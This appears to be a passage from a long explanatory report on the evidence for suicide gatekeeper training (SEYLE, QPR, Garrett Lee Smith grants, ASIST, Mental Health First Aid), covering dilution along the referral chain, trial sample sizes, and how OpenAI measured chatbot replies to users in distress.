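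If YAM is better, it may be because pupils who have learned about mental health can recognise a problem in themselves or a friend and look for help. QPR can help a pupil only if an adult notices that something is wrong and acts on it. Trained staff can also do little for pupils who avoid confiding in adults, as many of those at highest risk in Georgia seemed to do.

The analysis may also have put QPR at a disadvantage by excluding the pupils most clearly in trouble at the start, since gatekeepers look for people who are already in trouble. If trained teachers helped a boy who had attempted suicide the year before, the main result would not include him. It did include pupils who first became suicidal during the year, so QPR could still show an effect, but the trial tested it on only some of the people it is meant for.

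Another weakness is that the 12-month analysis covers only 73% of the pupils in the QPR schools and 77% of those in the control schools. The rest were excluded or provided no data. No pupil died by suicide during the study, so SEYLE provides no evidence about deaths.

Assessments of QPR also depend heavily on SEYLE. The Washington State Institute for Public Policy (WSIPP) tries to include every credible evaluation it can find when it rates a programme, but its *QPR Gatekeeper Training* relies on SEYLE alone. Its literature review dates from November 2020. The analysis covers two outcomes, and both differences from the control schools are small and not statistically significant.

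### US counties with funded programmes

The evidence on deaths comes mainly from the United States, where a federal grant programme reached enough young people for researchers to look for a change in suicide rates. Congress created the programme in 2004 through the Garrett Lee Smith Memorial Act (GLS), which funds youth suicide prevention in states, tribal communities and colleges. Goldston and Walrath (2023) review the programme's evaluations in *The Garrett Lee Smith Memorial Act*. Both have a stake in the subject, because Walrath is an executive at ICF, the company with the federal contract to evaluate GLS, and Goldston is a consultant to ICF on that work.

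Because the grants were not randomised, the evaluators used propensity score matching to compare counties that had GLS-funded gatekeeper training with similar counties that had none. A propensity score is the estimated probability that a county would get the programme, based here on its poverty, income, age structure, racial and ethnic composition, population, how rural it was and its past suicide rates.

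Suppose two counties both have a score of 30%, and only one of them received the programme. Based on the measured characteristics, both were equally likely to receive it. When researchers compare many such counties, a later difference in suicide rates is unlikely to come from poverty or age structure, but it could still come from something they did not measure.

*Effect of the Garrett Lee Smith Memorial Suicide Prevention Program* (2015) used this method to study suicide attempts. It compared 466 counties that ran GLS activities between 2006 and 2009 with 1,161 that did not. The data came from a national household survey with about 57,000 respondents in the GLS counties and 84,000 in the others. In the year after the activities, the GLS counties had 4.9 fewer attempts per 1,000 people aged 16 to 23. The researchers found no lasting difference after that year.

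*Impact of the Garrett Lee Smith youth suicide prevention program* (2015) used death records to compare 479 counties that had training with 1,616 that did not. In the year after training, the counties that had it recorded 1.33 fewer suicides per 100,000 people aged 10 to 24. The difference was mostly among those aged 10 to 18, and again it had disappeared by the second year.

*Long-term impact of the Garrett Lee Smith Youth Suicide Prevention Program* (Godoy Garraza, Kuiper and colleagues, 2019) extended the follow-up to 2015, with 525 GLS counties and 969 others. This time the difference lasted two years after a single year of activity. The table gives the main estimates from the three studies.

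| Outcome | Difference in GLS counties | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts, one year after | 4.9 fewer per 1,000 | 95% interval 1.8 to 8.0 |
| Suicides, one year after (data to 2010) | 1.33 fewer per 100,000 | P = .02 |
| Suicides, one year after (data to 2015) | 0.9 fewer per 100,000 | P = .029 |
| Suicides, two years after (data to 2015) | 1.1 fewer per 100,000 | P = .010 |
| Suicides in rural counties, two years after (data to 2015) | 2.4 fewer per 100,000 | P = .003 |

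A P value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the programme had no effect. The first estimate for suicides was 1.33 fewer deaths per 100,000, with P = .02. That implies a 95% interval of very roughly 0.2 to 2.5 fewer deaths per 100,000, so the true effect could be much smaller than the estimate or nearly twice as large.

Counties with several years of activity had fewer youth suicides than those with one. ACAMH's *Long-term youth suicide prevention programs can have sustained effects* gives the cumulative difference between four years of exposure and one as 3.32 fewer deaths per 100,000 young people over four years (interval 1.62 to 5.03) and 13.3 fewer over seven years (6.49 to 20.11). Lucas Godoy Garraza estimated at a conference that the activities had prevented nearly 900 youth suicides by 2015, according to MDedge News. But he and his colleagues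 found no significant evidence of lower rates three or more years after the activities stopped.

### Control outcomes and what they leave open

The evaluators also looked at outcomes that a youth programme should not change. Adult suicides and youth deaths from other causes did not fall in the GLS counties, and suicide attempts among people over 23 showed no significant difference. If these counties had simply been recovering faster from a recession or improving their hospitals, adult suicides would probably have fallen too, and youth deaths from other causes might have. These control outcomes make the findings considerably more convincing than a plain comparison of counties would be.

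Comparing adult suicides and other youth deaths would not reveal an advantage that affected only young people's mental health. States and tribes had to compete for the grants, and Goldston and Walrath acknowledge that the winners may have been better prepared to do prevention work or had more support from local organisations. A county whose schools were already hiring counsellors might be more likely both to get a grant and to see youth suicides fall. Adult suicides and other youth deaths would then stay the same, as the evaluators found.

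Timing could also mislead. A community may take up suicide prevention because several young people have recently died, and the rate tends to fall after an unusually bad period whatever anyone does. Matching on past suicide rates reduces this problem but may not remove it in small counties, where two or three deaths change the rate a great deal. This could help explain why the strongest effects were in small, rural counties. Another possible explanation is that a new programme has more to add there, because these counties have fewer mental health services and more stigma about seeking help.

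The size of the estimated effect is another reason for caution. The attempts estimate implies that GLS prevented about 79,000 attempts by the end of 2010, or about 29,000 at the low end of the interval. But from 2005 to 2019, screening and gatekeeper activities across the whole programme identified about 83,000 young people as at risk. Even if all of them would otherwise have attempted suicide, finding and referring them could hardly account for 79,000 prevented attempts in the first few years, and even 29,000 is high. Either most of the benefit came in ways these records miss, such as private conversations and calls to hotlines, or the estimate is too high.

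The published cost-benefit analysis found health care savings of about $4.50 for every dollar spent, but it calculated them from the same estimate of 79,000 prevented attempts.

### Why GLS cannot show what training achieved

SPRC's *The impact of the Garrett Lee Smith Youth Suicide Prevention Program* (2015) notes that the researchers in these studies treated gatekeeper training as a stable proxy for the rest of the programme. Nearly all grantees (97%) ran the training, so evaluators could use it to identify the counties where GLS was active.

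Besides training gatekeepers, grantees ran awareness campaigns, screening, crisis hotlines, support for people bereaved by suicide, and partnerships to connect young people with treatment. Each community chose its own mix. If the hotlines accounted for all the prevented deaths and the training for none, the evaluators would have seen the same difference between counties. The reverse is also possible, or training may work only where there is a good service to refer people to.

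The fading of the effect does not show whether training caused it. SPRC reports three explanations from the researchers: trained staff move on, those who stay need refresher courses, and communities lose their focus on the wider programme. The first two would be consistent with training having caused the effect, but the third would be consistent with anything GLS paid for having caused it.

Some GLS studies isolated features of the training, but they measured what gatekeepers did, not whether young people fared better as a result. In one randomised comparison with 661 trainees, neither role-play nor a booster session made a significant difference alone, but trainees who had both were more likely to identify and refer young people at risk than those who had only role-play. In a separate, non-randomised comparison, longer courses such as ASIST did better than QPR in some settings.

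In GLS records where information was available, 88% of young people referred to mental health services received a service within three months. That is encouraging, but a funded programme was tracking these young people, and a friend who passes on a phone number has no such system to support her.

Prevention work can also have unintended effects. Goldston and Walrath cite a case in which referrals fell after gatekeeper training and recovered only once enough of the school staff had taken the course. They also cite cases in which awareness lessons upset some pupils. They consider such effects exceptional, but an evaluation that measures only trainees' knowledge and confidence would not detect them.

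### Military, physician and tribal programmes

Supporters of gatekeeper training can also point to large cohort studies, which follow groups of people over time, in the armed forces and after programmes for doctors. According to *Gatekeeper training as a preventative intervention for suicide* (2009), these studies reported significant reductions in suicidal thoughts, attempts and deaths. The review calls the results promising, but adds that researchers still had to establish how gatekeeper training alone affected suicide rates and that the field needed randomised trials.

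The military evidence has the same difficulty as GLS. Goldston and Walrath group the US Air Force's programme with other "comprehensive" efforts, in which training was one of several components. An air force also controls its members' work, housing and medical care more than any school or town does, so it can change many things at once.

Doctors are unusual gatekeepers because they can treat the people they identify. A family doctor who learns to recognise depression may prescribe medication or arrange therapy the same day. If suicides then fall, the cause may be better treatment, which a teacher who takes a similar course cannot provide.

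The White Mountain Apache tribe's programme combined gatekeeper training with follow-up of each reported case. The tribe began tracking suicidal thoughts, attempts and deaths among its members in 2001, and used the system to decide what support each person needed. It received its first GLS grant in 2006. Compared with the five years before the programme, the suicide rate over the next six years was 38% lower overall and 23% lower among people aged 15 to 24. There was no comparison group, and rates in a small population can change sharply by chance. If the programme did cause the fall, the follow-up is at least as likely an explanation as the gatekeeper training.

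### ASIST on a crisis line

A trial on the US National Suicide Prevention Lifeline came closer to isolating the effect of a course on the people helped. Madelyn Gould, a suicide researcher at Columbia University, and her colleagues randomly assigned each of 17 crisis centres to one of three start dates for ASIST, and published the results in 2013. Centres still waiting for the course served as controls for those that had already had it. Two people from each centre spent five days learning to teach ASIST, then gave the two-day course to their fellow counsellors.

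Monitors listened silently to 1,507 calls from 1,410 suicidal people in 2008 and 2009, without knowing which centre they were hearing or whether the counsellor had taken ASIST. They rated what the counsellor did and how the caller's state changed during the call.

The monitors rated callers who had spoken to ASIST-trained counsellors as less depressed, less suicidal and less overwhelmed by the end of the call than other callers. The trained counsellors were more likely to explore reasons for living and mixed feelings about dying, and to ask about friends or relatives who could help. But they were no more likely to ask about suicide plans, intent or past attempts, and the monitors did not rate their help as more effective overall. LivingWorks (2016), the company that sells ASIST, quotes the researchers' explanation that the centres' ordinary training already covered much of the same material,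 especially on assessing risk.

Someone who looked only at the counsellors' overall ratings would have concluded that ASIST added nothing, and would have missed the difference in the callers. A checklist of risk questions would not have detected it either. Proxy measures, such as ratings of the helper, can therefore underestimate a benefit as well as exaggerate one. However, the monitors rated many things, so a few differences could be due to chance.

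LivingWorks argues that the findings should apply to all helpers, and even more to those with no earlier training. That goes beyond what the trial tested. The counsellors were experienced, and the callers had already decided to ask for help, so nobody had to notice a hidden problem or persuade a reluctant person to talk. In this respect a crisis line is more like a chatbot that a user has told about suicidal thoughts than like a classroom teacher. Counsellors' later behaviour on calls depended more on how competently their trainer had taught than on how closely the trainer had followed the manual.

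The trial's main outcome for callers was also very short-term. Earlier research gives some reason to care about a caller's state at the end of a call. *An evaluation of crisis hotline outcomes. Part 2* (2007) assessed 1,085 suicidal callers to eight US centres and followed up 380 of them within three weeks. Intent to die at the end of the call was the strongest predictor of later suicidality. But only 35% of callers took part in the follow-up, and the fact that intent predicts later suicidality does not by itself show that improving a caller's state prevents attempts.

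More recent studies of crisis lines also use reports from the people who contacted them. Gould and colleagues interviewed 437 suicidal adults about two weeks after they called the Lifeline (covered in Psychiatric News, 2025). Their paper, *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline* (2025), also describes an earlier evaluation of the Lifeline's text chat service, in which two-thirds of suicidal users said the chat had helped and nearly half said they felt less suicidal by the end. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures*, a 2026 review, found nine studies of telephone crisis lines, all of which reported less suicidal distress after calls.

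These results provide little evidence about training because they do not compare trained with untrained counsellors. A fall in distress during a call also does not show how much the call helped, because people tend to ring a crisis line when they feel at their worst, and some would have felt better an hour later anyway. The randomised ASIST trial deals with this second problem, since callers to both kinds of counsellor would have recovered similarly without help.

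### Recipients of Mental Health First Aid

Mental Health First Aid extends the gatekeeper idea beyond suicide. Its courses teach members of the public to recognise mental health problems, give immediate help and point people to services. Its evaluators have also had to ask whether the people who receive this help benefit from it.

Cochrane, a non-profit that publishes systematic reviews of health care, searched for randomised trials of the training published up to June 2023 and included 21, with 22,604 participants. Its reviewers looked for effects on mental health, use of services and harm in the communities where the training took place, and did not count trainees' knowledge as evidence of success. According to Personnel Today, they concluded from the 15 trials that compared the training with no intervention that it "may have little to no effect" on people's mental health.

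Cochrane uses the word "may" when the evidence is weak. As with QPR in SEYLE, the review did not show that the courses are useless. Evidently Cochrane, a blog about the organisation's reviews, urges researchers to measure mental health outcomes rather than first-aiders' knowledge, and to recruit enough people to reach a definite answer.

Supporters of the courses objected to such criticism. Pursuit's *Mental health first aid training works*, from the University of Melbourne, warns that it could mislead the public about well-researched benefits and discourage people from taking a valuable course. *Mental Health First Aid*, a systematic review of what trainees do and how recipients fare, describes substantial evidence of better knowledge, attitudes and intentions to help among trainees, but says that little is known about how their help supports the people who receive it.

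## Why gains in helpers may not show in outcomes

Training makes gatekeepers more knowledgeable and confident, but SEYLE did not settle whether it reduces suicide attempts among the pupils around them. People often confuse two explanations for this gap. One is dilution, where some of the benefit is lost at every step between the helper and the person in distress, until hardly any remains. The other is low statistical power, where training prevents a worthwhile number of attempts but the trials are too small to detect the effect. Both can be true at once, but the first is a reason to change the programme and the second to run a larger trial.

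### How a large gain becomes a small one

The following numbers are invented. Before training, gatekeepers recognise 30% of the suicidal people around them, and afterwards they recognise 50%. They ask half of the people they recognise about suicide. Half of those they ask accept a referral, half of those who accept attend, and the care cuts the risk of an attempt by a quarter. The fall in attempts due to training is then:

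0.20 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.00625, or about 0.6%

Training prevents about six suicide attempts in a group that would make 1,000 without any help. An evaluator who tested the trainees would still be correct to report a large improvement in recognition.

The next table starts from the position before training and shows what other improvements would achieve.

| Change | Attempts prevented per 1,000 |
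|---|---|
| None (30% recognised) | 9.4 |
| Recognition rises from 30% to 50% | 15.6 |
| Asking, acceptance or attendance rises from 50% to 70% | 13.1 |
| All three of these rise from 50% to 70% | 25.7 |
| Care cuts risk by 45% instead of 25% | 16.9 |
| Recognition rises from 30% to 100% | 31.3 |

Because the links multiply, an extra 20 percentage points would help most at the weakest link, which here is the effect of care. That link may also be the hardest to improve, and a clinic might raise attendance much more cheaply. Recognition is the next most valuable link to improve, but only because it starts at 30%. A chatbot that already recognises 90% of users in crisis could increase its total benefit by only a ninth by recognising all of them. Even perfect recognition would leave 969 of the 1,000 attempts in this example, since only one recognised person in eight reaches care.

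### People who do not reveal suicidal thoughts

The figure for the first link may be below 30% in some settings. McHugh, Corderoy and colleagues (2019), in *Association between suicidal ideation and suicide*, combined 71 studies that compared what people said about suicidal thoughts with whether they later died by suicide. About 60% of those who died had not expressed such thoughts at the earlier assessment. The figure was nearly 80% in non-psychiatric settings, which is where most gatekeepers are.

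Some of these people will have truthfully said no and become suicidal later, since suicidal thoughts can change over short periods and many of the studies followed people for years. *Predicting short-term suicide risk*, an editorial, cites several studies in which most patients who died had denied suicidal thoughts at their final interview. Concealment is a more likely explanation in those studies, though a patient's intent may still have changed after the interview.

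Surveys of people who have been suicidal measure concealment more directly. Hallford, Rusanov and colleagues pooled 94 studies in *Disclosure of suicidal ideation and behaviours* and found that 45.9% of people who had been suicidal had told someone. The share was lower among people who had died by suicide than in community samples. It was also lower for spoken disclosure than for writing online, which suggests that people may tell a chatbot about suicidal thoughts they would not mention to a teacher.

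Rodriguez, Bandel and colleagues (2024), in *Predictors and patterns of suicidal ideation disclosures among American adults*, found that 75.6% of 1,074 US adults who had ever had suicidal thoughts had told someone, a much higher figure. But the participants had had years to do so, and Hallford and colleagues also found more disclosure over longer periods. A gatekeeper has to find out while the person is in danger, so the lower figure is probably the better guide.

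### From recognition to treatment

SEYLE provides a real example of the later links. Before assigning schools to programmes, the researchers asked all 12,395 pupils, including those in Israel, whether they had attempted suicide or had serious suicidal thoughts in the previous two weeks. They offered an interview with a mental health professional to anyone who reported either. *Twelve-month service use, suicidality and mental health problems of European adolescents* (Kaess, Schnyder and colleagues, 2020) describes what happened to the 516 pupils who reported either.

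The researchers reached almost 80% of them, but only 194 (37.6%) came to the interview. Most of the others were unwilling, and fewer than 10% refused because they were already in contact with services. A year later, 362 of the 516 answered a follow-up questionnaire:

| Step | Pupils | Share of the 362 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported an attempt or serious suicidal thoughts | 362 | 100% |
| Attended the interview | 136 | 38% |
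| Received a referral | 71 | 20% |
| Used professional care within the year | 18 | 5% |

The invented example has a higher rate, with 12.5% of recognised people reaching care. Some of the loss in SEYLE was appropriate, because the professionals did not think everyone they saw needed a referral. But three-quarters of the pupils they referred reported no professional care. Eight of the 65 interviewed pupils without a referral found care anyway, so some of the 18 might have done so too.

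Pupils who attended the interview were less suicidal and less depressed a year later than those who did not, even after Kaess and colleagues adjusted for earlier symptoms and use of care. The interview may have helped, which would fit Quinnett's view that a conversation can lower risk without a referral. Or the pupils willing to attend may have been more likely to recover anyway. Suicidal thoughts also declined among pupils who used no professional care, so a clinic that followed only its own patients would have seen an improvement even if its treatment did nothing.

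Kaess and colleagues' figures also provide limited evidence of QPR's effect on the suicidal pupils whom SEYLE's main analysis excluded. In schools where staff took QPR, these pupils had 0.47 times the odds of using professional care compared with those in control schools (95% interval about 0.17 to 1.3, calculated from the standard error). There is no sign that trained staff brought more of these pupils into care, but only 45 pupils across all the groups used any, and the researchers had already offered all the suicidal pupils an interview.

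A randomised comparison within SEYLE avoids the problem of willing pupils differing from unwilling ones. In *The impact of school-based screening on service use in adolescents at risk*, Lustig, Kaess and colleagues (2022) studied the schools where professionals screened pupils for a wider range of problems. Of the 1,314 pupils who screened positive, 535 (41%) attended an interview and 149 received a referral. Over the year, 53 pupils in the screening group (4%) used professional care, compared with 40 of 1,269 similar pupils in the control group (3%). The odds ratio was 1.40 (interval 0.89 to 2.22).

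This looks like dilution, because if care prevented a quarter of attempts, putting one more pupil in 100 into care would reduce attempts by only about 0.2%. However, the screening criteria were so broad that they included spending more than five hours a day on media, and 62% of pupils met at least one. Many of those who never saw a therapist may therefore not have needed one.

### Reluctance and waiting lists

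The Dutch evaluation by von Spreckelsen and colleagues helps explain why some people whose distress is recognized don't reach care. Of the 239 trainees who described their experiences of helping, 13% mentioned resistance from the young person and 8% mentioned problems with the availability of help, such as long waiting lists. Both problems were probably more common than these figures suggest, because the questions were open-ended and trainees wrote about whatever came to mind.

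Trainees can sometimes negotiate with a person who resists help, but they can do much less about a waiting list. For example, one student refused to let her parents know, so the trainee offered her a choice between telling them and seeing a family doctor, and she chose the doctor.

Quinnett argues that the ability to find suicidal people is growing while competent services are limited or stagnant. The QPR Institute alone trained about 500,000 gatekeepers in 2019. His argument supports the longer course he is promoting, but the concern is reasonable. If a clinic can see 20 new patients a month and already has a queue, ten more referrals will not increase the number it treats. The extra referrals help only if the clinic sees people in greater danger first, and they may lengthen everyone else's wait. When a clinic is full, the later percentages in the invented example would fall as recognition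 rose.

Before the trial, SEYLE's organisers identified local health services and warned them to expect more referrals, according to the trial protocol, *Saving and Empowering Young Lives in Europe (SEYLE)* (Wasserman, Carli and colleagues, 2010). Staff who took QPR also received cards with the services' contact details to hand to pupils. These steps make referral easier, but they do not increase the number of appointments a clinic can offer.

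### What the care achieves

Finally, outcomes depend on whether the help itself works. For crisis lines, *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures* found consistent falls in distress after calls. But the studies measured distress in very different ways, so it is hard to say how large the benefit is, and how long it lasts is a separate question.

*Effects of Digital Psychotherapy on Suicide*, a 2024 meta-analysis, reports a moderate benefit of 0.49 standard deviations compared with control groups (interval 0.22 to 0.75). Most of the results behind this figure concern suicidal thoughts rather than attempts or deaths, and the results varied widely between studies. Half a standard deviation on a scale of suicidal thoughts also can't easily be converted into a percentage of attempts prevented.

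Results for men are less encouraging. *Effectiveness and gender-tailoring of suicide prevention interventions for men*, a 2026 review, includes five randomised trials that measured suicidal thoughts. None found a significant effect, nor did either of the two trials that measured attempts or self-injury. At one service, the share of users reporting suicidal thoughts fell by 55% over time, but the result did not differ significantly from the comparison group's.

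People who reach treatment may still be in danger, so an evaluator cannot count every completed referral as a death prevented. Von Spreckelsen and colleagues cite a finding that three in five of the young people who died by suicide in the Netherlands had received treatment at specialist mental health facilities. This does not show that treatment fails, because such facilities see the people at highest risk and nobody knows how many others they saved. The 25% reduction in the invented example is a guess that these reviews neither confirm nor rule out.

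### How many people a trial needs

Low power would produce the same disappointing results even if every link worked reasonably well. The number of people a trial needs in each arm, or group, to compare two proportions is approximately:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

- **n** is the number of people in each arm.
- **p₁ and p₂** are the shares of people who have the outcome, such as an attempt, without and with the programme.
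- **p₁(1 − p₁) and p₂(1 − p₂)** measure how much a yes-or-no outcome varies between people in each arm.
- **p₁ − p₂** is the difference the trial is meant to detect. Because it is squared, halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of people needed.
- **z₁** sets the risk of a false alarm. It is 1.96 if researchers accept a 5% chance of finding a significant difference when the programme has no effect.
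- **z₂** sets the power, which is the chance of detecting a difference that does exist. It is 0.84 for 80% power.

With these usual choices, (z₁ + z₂)² is about 7.85.

SEYLE's planners expected 3% of control pupils to attempt suicide and hoped to halve that to 1.5%. The sample-size formula gives 7.85 × 0.0439 / 0.015², or about 1,530 pupils per arm. The protocol aimed for 250 pupils per arm in each of 11 countries, or 2,750 per arm, which left a reasonable margin for dropout and for similarities between pupils in the same school.

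But only 1.51% of the control pupils reported an attempt. At that rate, a trial would need about 3,080 pupils in each arm to detect even a halving of risk. It would need about 13,000 in each arm to detect a fall from 1.51% to 1.11%, the difference SEYLE observed for QPR, and SEYLE's analysis had roughly a sixth of that. If QPR really had reduced attempts by that much, a trial of SEYLE's size would have had only about a 20% chance of finding a significant difference.

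Small trials can also overestimate a programme's benefit. With SEYLE's numbers, a reduction has to be more than 40% to reach significance, so a programme with a true reduction of 20% would get a significant result only if chance more than doubled its apparent benefit. This is a reason for some caution about YAM's significant result, a reduction in attempts of about half.

Assigning whole schools increases the numbers further, because pupils at the same school tend to resemble each other and each one adds less new information. Researchers multiply n by a design effect:

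1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Here m is the number of pupils in each school or class. The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures how alike those pupils are, from 0 (no more alike than pupils picked at random) to 1 (identical). In the protocol for *Effectiveness of the holistic primary school-based intervention MindMatters*, with 15 pupils per class and an ICC of 0.01, the required sample size rises from 2,066 to 2,355. In *The Sources of Strength Australia Project*, with 300 pupils per school and an ICC of 0.04, the design effect is 12.96.

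For a trial like SEYLE with 50 analysed pupils per school, an ICC of 0.01 would raise the required sample from 13,000 to about 19,400 pupils per arm, or nearly 390 schools. SEYLE's QPR arm had 40 schools. The ICC for suicide attempts might be lower, since it tends to be small for rare events, but even without clustering the trial would need 260 schools per arm.

### Deaths and other rare outcomes

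Deaths are much rarer than attempts. Suppose that 10 in every 100,000 people die by suicide each year and a programme reduces this by 20%, to eight. To distinguish that difference from chance, a one-year trial would need about 3.5 million people in each arm, enough for around 350 deaths in the control arm and 280 in the programme arm. Following 350,000 people per arm for ten years would give similar numbers, but only if the effect lasted, and in the GLS counties it faded within a few years.

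Researchers can reduce the numbers by choosing a more common outcome. This table gives the sample each target requires before any allowance for clustering.

| Difference to detect | People in each arm |
|---|---|
| Suicidal thoughts, from 19% to 15% | 1,433 |
| Attempts, from 3% to 1.5% | 1,530 |
| Attempts, from 1.51% to 1.11% | 13,000 |
| Attempts and deaths combined, from 0.215% to 0.190% | 614,675 |
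| Deaths, from 10 to 8 per 100,000 | 3.5 million |

The figure for suicidal thoughts comes from *Evaluation of the SPIRIT Integrated Suicide Prevention Programme*, the protocol for a trial in rural India. The programme aims to reduce suicides and attempts by 20%, but the planners based the size of its school trial on suicidal thoughts.

The combined figure comes from *The PRINTEMPS study*, a French trial of a suicide prevention app and website. It is based on a stricter false-alarm rate of 2.5% because the trial compares two programmes with one control group. Only whole towns and districts could supply so many people. The number of clusters depended on how many local authorities were willing to take part, which was 34.

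Dilution makes the power problem far worse. In the invented example, training reduces attempts by 0.6%. Starting from SEYLE's control rate of 1.51%, a trial would need about 26 million pupils in each arm to detect that reduction. The intermediate links are easier to study because the events are common. About 680 people at risk in each arm would be enough to detect a rise from 10% to 15% in the share who reach care. If that share does not rise, dilution is the likelier explanation for finding no effect on attempts, at least for any benefit that depends on referral.

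The example also casts some doubt on SEYLE's best estimate for QPR, a 26% reduction from 1.51% to 1.11%. In the example, even perfect recognition prevents only 3% of attempts. If the real chain is similar, most of the observed difference must be due to chance, or QPR must work in some way other than referral.

### Null results, wide intervals and unmeasured outcomes

A null result supports the conclusion that a programme has little effect only if the confidence interval is narrow. Suppose a future trial had 13,000 pupils in each arm, no clustering, and attempt rates of 1.5% in both. The confidence interval for the difference would run from about −0.3 to +0.3 percentage points. The researchers could say that the training probably does not reduce attempts by more than about a fifth in schools like these. They still could not say that it prevents no attempts, since a 0.6% reduction in attempts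 would fit the result about as well.

When the interval is wide, as it was for QPR in SEYLE, we can conclude only that the trial did not settle the question. The same applies to Lustig and colleagues' result on the use of care, where screening might have more than doubled the odds that a pupil would get professional help, or slightly reduced them.

A study that did not measure an outcome gives no direct evidence for or against an effect on it. Von Spreckelsen and colleagues acknowledge that they have no data on how the conversations turned out for the young people, such as how many entered treatment, so their study did not test whether the young people benefited. The trainees' large gains in confidence cannot substitute for these data, because those gains could accompany a substantial fall in attempts or one as small as 0.6%. Even measuring an outcome may add little evidence if it is rare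 enough. In the review of programmes for men, the only study to report deaths by suicide recorded none in either group over 12 months, so the programme's effect on deaths is unknown.

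## How AI developers measure distress recognition

Researchers who evaluate gatekeeper courses almost never hear what a trainee says to a suicidal person. A company that runs a chatbot has a written record of the conversation, and it can send the same difficult message to two versions of a model and compare the replies. Developers measure recognition mostly through those replies. A good reply suggests that the model noticed the distress, but a bad one may mean that it missed the distress or that it noticed and responded badly.

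### OpenAI's procedure in October 2025

OpenAI gave a detailed account of its method in October 2025, when it updated GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model. The work covered psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance, which means attachment to the chatbot at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations. The main steps were:

1. Staff wrote a taxonomy for each area, which is the company's name for its guides to good and bad replies. Outside clinicians reviewed the definitions.
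2. The company used the taxonomies to train the model.
3. An automated grader scored the model's replies in more than 1,000 deliberately hard conversations for each area.
4. Psychiatrists and psychologists rated more than 1,800 replies from the new model and older ones.
5. The company estimated how often replies to real users fell short of the taxonomies.

In one published example, a user believes that passing aircraft are stealing his thoughts. The model's reply acknowledges his fear, tells him plainly that no aircraft can do this, offers calming exercises and suggests contacting a doctor, a friend or the 988 line.

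When a company uses one taxonomy for both training and scoring, the test covers what the company tried to teach. But if the taxonomy leaves something out, or favours replies that distressed people find cold, the training will teach the mistake and the grader will reward it. Quizzing QPR trainees on the QPR steps has much the same problem. Training towards a measure can also make it a less reliable indicator of what it was meant to represent.

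### Three measures of the same update

The table shows how much each measure improved. A reply is "failing" if it did not comply with the taxonomy or, in the last column, if clinicians judged it undesired.

| Area | Failing replies, automated test | Fall, automated test | Fall, live traffic | Fall, clinicians' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis and mania | 73% to 8% | 89% | 65% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 23% to 9% | 61% | 65% | 52% |
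| Emotional reliance | 50% to 3% | 94% | about 80% | 42% |

Clinicians saw the smallest improvement in every area, but the columns are not strictly comparable. The automated and live figures compare the update with the August 2025 GPT-5, whereas the clinicians compared it with GPT-4o, an older model. The clinicians would have seen an improvement smaller than 39% over the August GPT-5 if they preferred that model to GPT-4o, and a larger one if they preferred GPT-4o.

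The live and clinical figures are also only relative. A 65% fall could take failing replies from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%, and OpenAI did not say which is closer. For self-harm, the company introduced other safeguards along with the new model, so the model may not explain all of the live improvement.

The choice of test conversations probably inflates the improvement shown in the automated results. OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so that scores would have room to improve. If two models each failed in 10% of conversations, independently of each other, the newer one would pass about 900 of 1,000 conversations that the older one had failed, despite being no better overall. The real tests were less extreme, since the August model passed 27% of the conversations on psychosis and mania and 77% of those on self-harm. But some of its failures will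 have been due to chance, and a new model would not repeat them. Communities that start a prevention programme after an unusually bad year tend to see an improvement for the same reason.

A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a model to describe its safety tests. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) came out on the same day as the announcement and gives almost the same scores for mental health and emotional reliance, but it describes the measure as a check that the model did not produce anything OpenAI's policies disallow. This is a lower standard than an ideal reply, because a model could avoid all disallowed content and still never ask about suicide or suggest anyone to call.

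The addendum also reports separate self-harm results for users' intent and for instructions. Compliance rose from 87.4% to 93.3% on the intent test and from 80.5% to 89.0% on the instructions test, so failures fell by 47% and 44%. Together with the three figures in the table, these results give five estimates of how much the update reduced bad replies on self-harm, ranging from 44% to 65%.

In November, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.1 gave new scores for the same two versions of GPT-5. The improvement on the intent test had disappeared, with both versions scoring 89.3%. The improvement on the instructions test had grown, with the earlier version scoring 85.8% and the later one 94.3%. OpenAI warns in later cards that its policies, graders and test sets change, and that readers should generally not compare scores between cards. A compliance rate is therefore much more useful for comparing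 models in the same round of testing than as a lasting fact about any one model.

### Disagreement among clinicians

Two clinicians who rated the same reply agreed on whether it was desirable 71% to 77% of the time, which OpenAI calls fair reliability. With more than 1,000 test conversations, chance alone would move a 92% score by less than two percentage points either way. Disagreement over what counts as a good reply is a much larger source of uncertainty in the score.

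A simple model shows how. Assume that every reply has a right verdict, which most experts would reach after careful discussion, and that a single clinician departs from it at random 15% of the time. Two clinicians will then agree about 74% of the time (0.85² + 0.15²), in line with what OpenAI found. If 92% of a model's replies are truly good, one clinician will approve only about 79% of them:

0.92 × 0.85 + 0.08 × 0.15 = 0.794

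If only 27% of replies are good, the same clinician will approve about 34%. A real fall in bad replies from 73% to 8%, an 89% reduction, would then look like a fall from 66% to 21%, a 69% reduction. Clinicians' ratings can therefore show a smaller improvement than an automated grader's even when the improvement is real, which may explain part of the gap in the table.

The disagreement may not be random, though. Some clinicians may want a chatbot to ask directly about suicide, while others may want it to hand the user over to a person as soon as possible. In that case, many replies have no single right verdict, and a 92% score means the model follows the approach written into the taxonomy. OpenAI did not report alongside these results how often its automated grader agreed with the clinicians, which would have helped show whose judgement the score reflects.

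The clinicians disagreed about 23% to 29% of replies, so on average they must have rejected at least 12% to 15% of the replies they saw. If each of two clinicians had rejected only 8%, they could have disagreed about at most 16%. These higher rejection rates don't contradict the 92% score, because some of the replies came from older models and the conversations may have been different. But it would be wrong to read that score as the share of replies that clinicians approved.

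### Rare events in live traffic

Estimates from live traffic avoid the problem of artificially hard conversations, but the company has to find the relevant conversations first. Sensitivity and specificity measure how well a detector does this. Sensitivity is the share of people at risk whom it flags, and specificity is the share of everyone else whom it does not flag.

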